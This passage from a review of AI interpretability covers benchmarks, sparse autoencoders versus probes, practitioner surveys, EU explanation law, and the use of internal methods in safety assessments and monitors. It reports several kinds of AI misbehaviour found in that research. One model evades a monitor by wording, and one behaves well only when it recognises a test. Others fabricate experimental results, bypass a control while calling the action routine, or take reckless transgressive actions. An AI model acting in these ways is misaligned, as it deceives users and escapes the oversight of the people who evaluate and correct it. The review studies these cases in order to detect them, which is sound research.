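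Every method did badly on the "carry the one" step in adding two-digit numbers. In Gemma-2, average scores were between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. Nobody had built a carry variable into the model, so the researchers could not tell whether the model lacks one or stores it in a form the methods can't read.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further progress in a later competition on the same benchmark. In the circuit half, combining the rankings of several methods and discarding connections whose effect changed sign between data samples both helped, but the winner depended on the metric. In the other half, adding a nonlinear step to distributed alignment search raised its average score for locating a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%.

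Arad and colleagues warn that the second gain may be partly illusory. A nonlinear method that is flexible enough can appear to find variables that the model doesn't contain, much as a powerful probe can learn to compute labels itself. The benchmark doesn't penalise this because it includes no models known to lack the variable.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Some tests use text that people have already labelled, so researchers don't have to plant an answer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 labelled text datasets, covering questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet is happy. They compared probes that read a sparse autoencoder's features with probes that read the activations directly, mainly in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

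For each question, they selected the 16 or 128 internal features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and fitted a linear probe to those. They hoped that a probe using a few meaningful features would need less data than one using thousands of raw activations, and would be less affected by misleading data. They compared it with five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network.

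If researchers try many sparse autoencoders and report the best result, some will beat other methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by imagining two engineers. One chooses among the five standard methods by their scores on validation data, and the other can also choose a sparse autoencoder probe. They then compared the engineers only by their chosen methods' scores on fresh test data.

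| Condition | Range tested | Effect of adding sparse autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse; chosen for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets, e.g. translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

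(In the last two rows, the validation data is no guide to the test data, so the researchers compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.)

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single internal feature did this with an AUC-ROC of 0.99 in English, but scored 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. It activated on the English words but not at all on their French translation. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the data used to produce that description.

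Earlier work from Anthropic found a slight advantage, on one dataset, for sparse autoencoder probes that used every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 datasets and found that 19.6% of the time they beat ordinary probes that used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to combine tokens, so more than half of the apparent wins came from a weak baseline.

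Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers find errors in the data. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature was active on many ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical". A vote by three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression could also be used to find the mislabelled sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on those sentences.

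Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results in March 2025. Its probes for harmful intent in users' requests did worse on unfamiliar data when they used sparse autoencoder features instead of the activations, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. These results aren't fully independent confirmation of Kantamneni's study, because Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was also that study's senior author. The results from Mueller and colleagues and from AuditBench, which come from largely different groups and different tasks, agree with these findings.

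A few results favour sparse autoencoders. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related data, though Kantamneni and colleagues note that the ordinary probes there read only a single token. Newer sparse autoencoder designs may be slightly better for probing, but the trend across eight designs was not statistically significant. All of these comparisons use concepts that someone had already labelled, so they provide little evidence about whether sparse autoencoders can serve their original purpose of suggesting concepts nobody has thought to label. The regulation example in AuditBench suggests that they sometimes can.

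### How far planted results carry over

A miss rate measured on models with planted properties applies to an ordinary model only if planted and learned properties are about equally hard to find. Planted ones may well be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning could infer the subject of the training data much better than one that only prompted the model. A habit a model picked up gradually from billions of documents may leave no such trace, and there may be no earlier version of the model without the habit for comparison.

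Some tools may succeed by recovering the training data used to plant a behaviour. One AuditBench behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Chat alone rarely revealed it and no internal tool helped, but assisted user sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training against disclosure. When the models were asked to write users' messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because their training data contained many such users. Similarly, assisted text completion found 87% of behaviours in one group of document-trained models, which had been trained to continue plain text, but its average on the models trained on conversations works out at about 31%.

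Planted properties can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the models not to disclose them, while many natural habits show up in ordinary conversation. Across AuditBench, the miss rate ranges from 13% for the best tool on the easiest group of models to an average of 78% across tools on the hardest group. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model with a naturally learned fault, so the cautious choice for an auditor who has found nothing is to assume a miss rate from the harder groups.

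For some properties, researchers can't be sure what they have planted. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a deception detector requires examples we can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that we don't have them. They mean strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. This includes a poker player's bluff but not a stick insect's camouflage. It probably also excludes a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, since the model may have learned a reflex without any aim to affect what Alice believes.

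In one of their examples, training rewarded another loan model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. If a deception detector doesn't flag this model, we don't know whether to count that as a miss.

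A model prompted to deceive may not be lying. If it is told to play a secret agent, it may only be following instructions in a story. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that a false statement is no longer a lie. Smith and colleagues consider fine-tuned models promising, but think their motives and beliefs are about as hard to establish as any other model's. They suggest varying the situation, for instance by changing what the listener appears to believe, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

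Most AuditBench labels avoid this difficulty because they describe what a model does, which researchers can confirm. One label, however, describes a model that "secretly wants" users to become attached to it and steers conversations accordingly. The training conversations demonstrate the steering. An investigator who finds this behaviour has correctly identified what the model does, but the test gives no evidence that the tool can detect what a model wants.

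## How far each approach is used in practice

AuditBench and MIB measure what methods can find when specialists set up the problem. How much banks, hospitals and AI companies rely on the same methods is a separate question with at least four parts: whether people can get the tools, whether there is an agreed way to check an explanation, whether people use the methods routinely, and whether the results change decisions.

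| | Post-hoc explainability | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Available tools | High: many free packages, often needing only queries | Medium: good for open models, mostly private for commercial ones |
| Agreed standards for checking an explanation | Low | Low, despite some shared benchmarks |
| Routine use | Fairly high among people who explain models at all | Low in general, but regular in Anthropic's safety assessments |
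| Decisions that changed | Few documented cases | Few documented cases, mostly changes to safety tests |

Nobody seems to have surveyed both families in the same way, so these ratings are rough.

### What practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explainability method. Twenty-four of them (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and together these respondents used 16 different techniques. Eighteen respondents said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said they chose one because it was popular, and only 10 cited rigorous research as a reason.

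Fifteen respondents (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight (23.5%) assumed explanations were faithful or did not evaluate their faithfulness. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, and only four ran user studies. Comparison with expert knowledge can catch an absurd explanation, but it also favours explanations that match what the expert would have used, even if the model used something else.

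Even so, 26 respondents (76.5%) called the methods at least moderately helpful. The most common aims were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust (20 respondents each), followed by debugging (18). An explanation can help with some tasks without being faithful. For example, an odd SHAP score might lead an engineer to open an applicant's file and find a wrong label, which is useful even if the score was misleading. Unfaithful explanations are more dangerous when the aim is trust, because they can persuade people to rely on a model for bad reasons.

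The survey had only 34 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the 44.1% figure would run from about 29% to 61%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more eager to take part, and they cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. All the respondents had already used explainability methods, so the survey can't show how common the methods are among everyone who builds models. Some had used mechanistic methods, so the 76.5% figure doesn't apply to feature attribution alone.

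There is much less evidence that explanations change decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that they rarely do, and that people often generate explanations and then discard them. Thirteen respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow. In one example, a saliency map correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, but it doesn't help her diagnose the lesion or decide what to do next.

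Researchers have meanwhile turned towards model internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% covered concept-based explanations (including sparse autoencoders), 19% mechanistic interpretability, and 18% feature attribution and saliency maps. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% included a user study. The language model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 spot checks, so small differences between these percentages don't mean much.

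### What the law requires

Only three of the 34 respondents mentioned regulatory compliance as a goal, although the law already gives some people a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for its main elements and the AI system's role in it.

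Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported that an amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for systems of this kind is 2 December 2027. Since the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, it is doubtful whether a rejected loan applicant can rely on it before then.

The EU's data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an Austrian credit check that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula. It may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

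These duties mainly concern the first question, which inputs influenced an output, as it applies to one person's decision. The court's suggestion is close to running the loan model again with a different income, which needs neither SHAP nor access to the network's activations. A list of attention heads would be useless to the applicant. The "role" of the system also includes facts about the bank, such as whether an employee reviewed the output, which no method that studies only the model can supply.

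### Internal methods in safety assessments

Most of the public evidence about routine use of internal methods comes from Anthropic, which describes them in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. An early case involved Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

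Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the activations during the safety tests:

h′ = h − α(h_test − h_real)

where α sets the strength of the change. With this steering, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The result changed the assessment, since the 0% had mostly measured how well the model recognised tests. Anthropic still released the model. Google DeepMind's team also warns that behaviour after steering may be a side effect of the intervention.

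Internal methods became a regular part of Anthropic's assessments in 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how its method helped diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before release, including cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't mention it. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, internal evidence suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that suppressing Opus 4.7's internal signs of test awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the issue before release. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took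 reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

The fullest description is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The investigator used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model wrote, or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

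In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version had won decisively in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. The descriptions at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A careful reader could have worked out from the transcript that the claim was false, but the descriptions add some evidence that the model represented it as false and wasn't simply confused. Anthropic reports no intervention to confirm this, so it remains a hypothesis by the standard that Šekrst and Geld propose.

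Anthropic listed ten such patterns, including bypassing a control while describing the action as routine, and judged that none indicated significant misalignment. Because the investigator saw mostly flagged transcripts, the findings don't show how common the patterns are in ordinary use. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also examined 800 transcripts, without using activations, to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming. Internal methods therefore supplemented the behavioural evidence in this assessment but had little visible effect on its conclusions.

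*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects to an earlier assessment because its evaluators came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The objection also applies to the later analysis, because the investigator and both halves of the natural language autoencoder are versions of Claude. Human review helps, but the reviewers start from what Claude has selected and grouped.

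### Monitors that run all the time

A pre-release assessment can take weeks, but a monitor has to check each conversation as it happens, using little compute. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes monitoring its own agents with another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which reads what the agents write, including their reasoning. This works only if the writing reveals what the agents are doing.

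That may be changing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now gives priority to monitors that read activations and to finding the causes of misbehaviour after it occurs. The team has already contributed to investigations of incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests.

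Google DeepMind has put probes that detect misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini (Kramár et al., *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, 2026). Probes suit this job because they add only a small calculation to activations the model already computes. They are the technique closest to everyday use among those that examine a model's internals, but a plain probe isn't a mechanistic method on the narrow definition, because it doesn't explain how the model works.

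No agreed standard exists for deciding when an internal explanation is good enough to act on. Barez and colleagues call for standardised evaluation and propose a framework with five dimensions. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. A developer who mistakes a partial account of a model for a complete one might test the model's behaviour less thoroughly than a developer with no account.

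### Cost, access and skill

| Method | Access | Main cost | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP or LIME | Queries | Repeated runs of the model, often seconds or minutes | Basic programming, and care in choosing a reference input |
| Probe or steering vector | Activations | Labelled examples, or sometimes one pair of prompts | Knowing which concept to test and how to rule out side effects |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations, plus two trainable copies of the model | Training the copies | Specialist to train, but anyone can read the output |
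| Attribution graph | Weights and a trained transcoder | Training, then hours of work per prompt | Specialist |
| Circuit analysis of a large model | Weights | Up to months of work | Specialist |

The simplest internal methods take little more work than attribution if the researcher already has the activations and knows which concept to look for. Working out an unknown mechanism takes much more. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 Google DeepMind study in which researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

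In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) complains that current methods still focus on simple tasks and small models, and calls for more automation. The Claude-based investigator automates some of the work, which saves skilled labour, but someone still has to check whether its hypotheses are true.

Lack of access is harder to solve with automation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and the autoencoders they trained for popular open models. Outsiders can study those models, but they can't repeat the analysis of Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic has not released its weights. A bank that buys access to a model through an online service also lacks the weights needed for this analysis.

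### The case for a pragmatic turn

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to understand. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for the eventual goal. The hidden-objective audit by human teams is one such task. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops something more complicated only if those fail.

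Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 improving by measuring how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. It later concluded that it had learned little from these scores about whether the autoencoders were useful, and that it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that, on such tasks, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but did worse than probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they were interested in.

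The team's main example is the Sonnet 4.5 case, where the best method was a steering vector from one pair of prompts. It beat sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, and the researchers needed only a partial understanding of the model. But one success doesn't show that simple methods will usually be enough. Google DeepMind accepts that proxy tasks can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

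### The defence of full reverse-engineering

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two main reasons for continuing to aim at full understanding. First, it could distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. He compares this to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of adding print statements and guessing. Second, future AI may look very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

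Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal view, also disagrees that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers could, for example, write an explanation of when each internal feature activates, predict its activations from the explanation alone, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanations were complete, the model would perform as well as before. He writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest such tests. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, but it also shows that existing techniques are far from the goal.

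Gao cites the small size of recent circuits as evidence of progress. A well-known 2022 circuit for the name task used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they found these circuits in new models they had trained to have few connections. Gao guesses that the technique could extend to existing models, and his nearer goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

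A commenter on his essay argues that full understanding is impossible even in principle, because a person can't hold all of a large model's detail in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts brings back the difficulty of proving a negative, because something elsewhere in the model could overturn the answer. The commenter adds that if the ambitious camp accepts strong but incomplete evidence, its aim is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

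Another commenter thinks the difference matters once developers start training against what their tools detect. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in a way that the probe can't read, so the probe becomes less useful the more the developer relies on it. A deeper account of what causes the deception might let the developer remove the cause. This is a good reason to continue some ambitious research, although nobody has yet shown that such an account would remain reliable under the same kind of training.

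### Return on investment

A May 2025 article in AI Frontiers took the most critical position, arguing that a decade of interpretability work had produced "roughly nonexistent" returns and that funders should scale it down. Later safety assessments are evidence against the claim about returns if any work with a model's internals counts as interpretability. But steering Sonnet 4.5 was much closer to the work on patterns across many neurons that the article recommended than to tracing circuits, so the critics can reasonably cite it as support.

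In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Google DeepMind's own, milder conclusion is that full reverse-engineering is one bet among several, and that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical tasks.

A commenter from the opposite side worried that the field was giving up on fundamental science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, and that requiring work to be useful within ten years would have discouraged them. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risks from AI. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides have part of the answer, and credits the pragmatists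 with grounding their work in actual behaviour and data.

A new result could still change which approaches people use. In autumn 2026, researchers claimed that individual neurons mostly have a single interpretable meaning, which would make labelling a network far easier than research on superposition suggests. In *AI #191*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this excellent news but thinks the first reactions exaggerated it. Commercial interest has also grown. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, though this is evidence of demand rather than of results.

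Anthropic, long the main centre for the ambitious programme, has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. Lindsey writes that his team's priorities shifted substantially during 2026, from trying to fully explain models to doing research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team continues some basic research on how models think and how training generalises.
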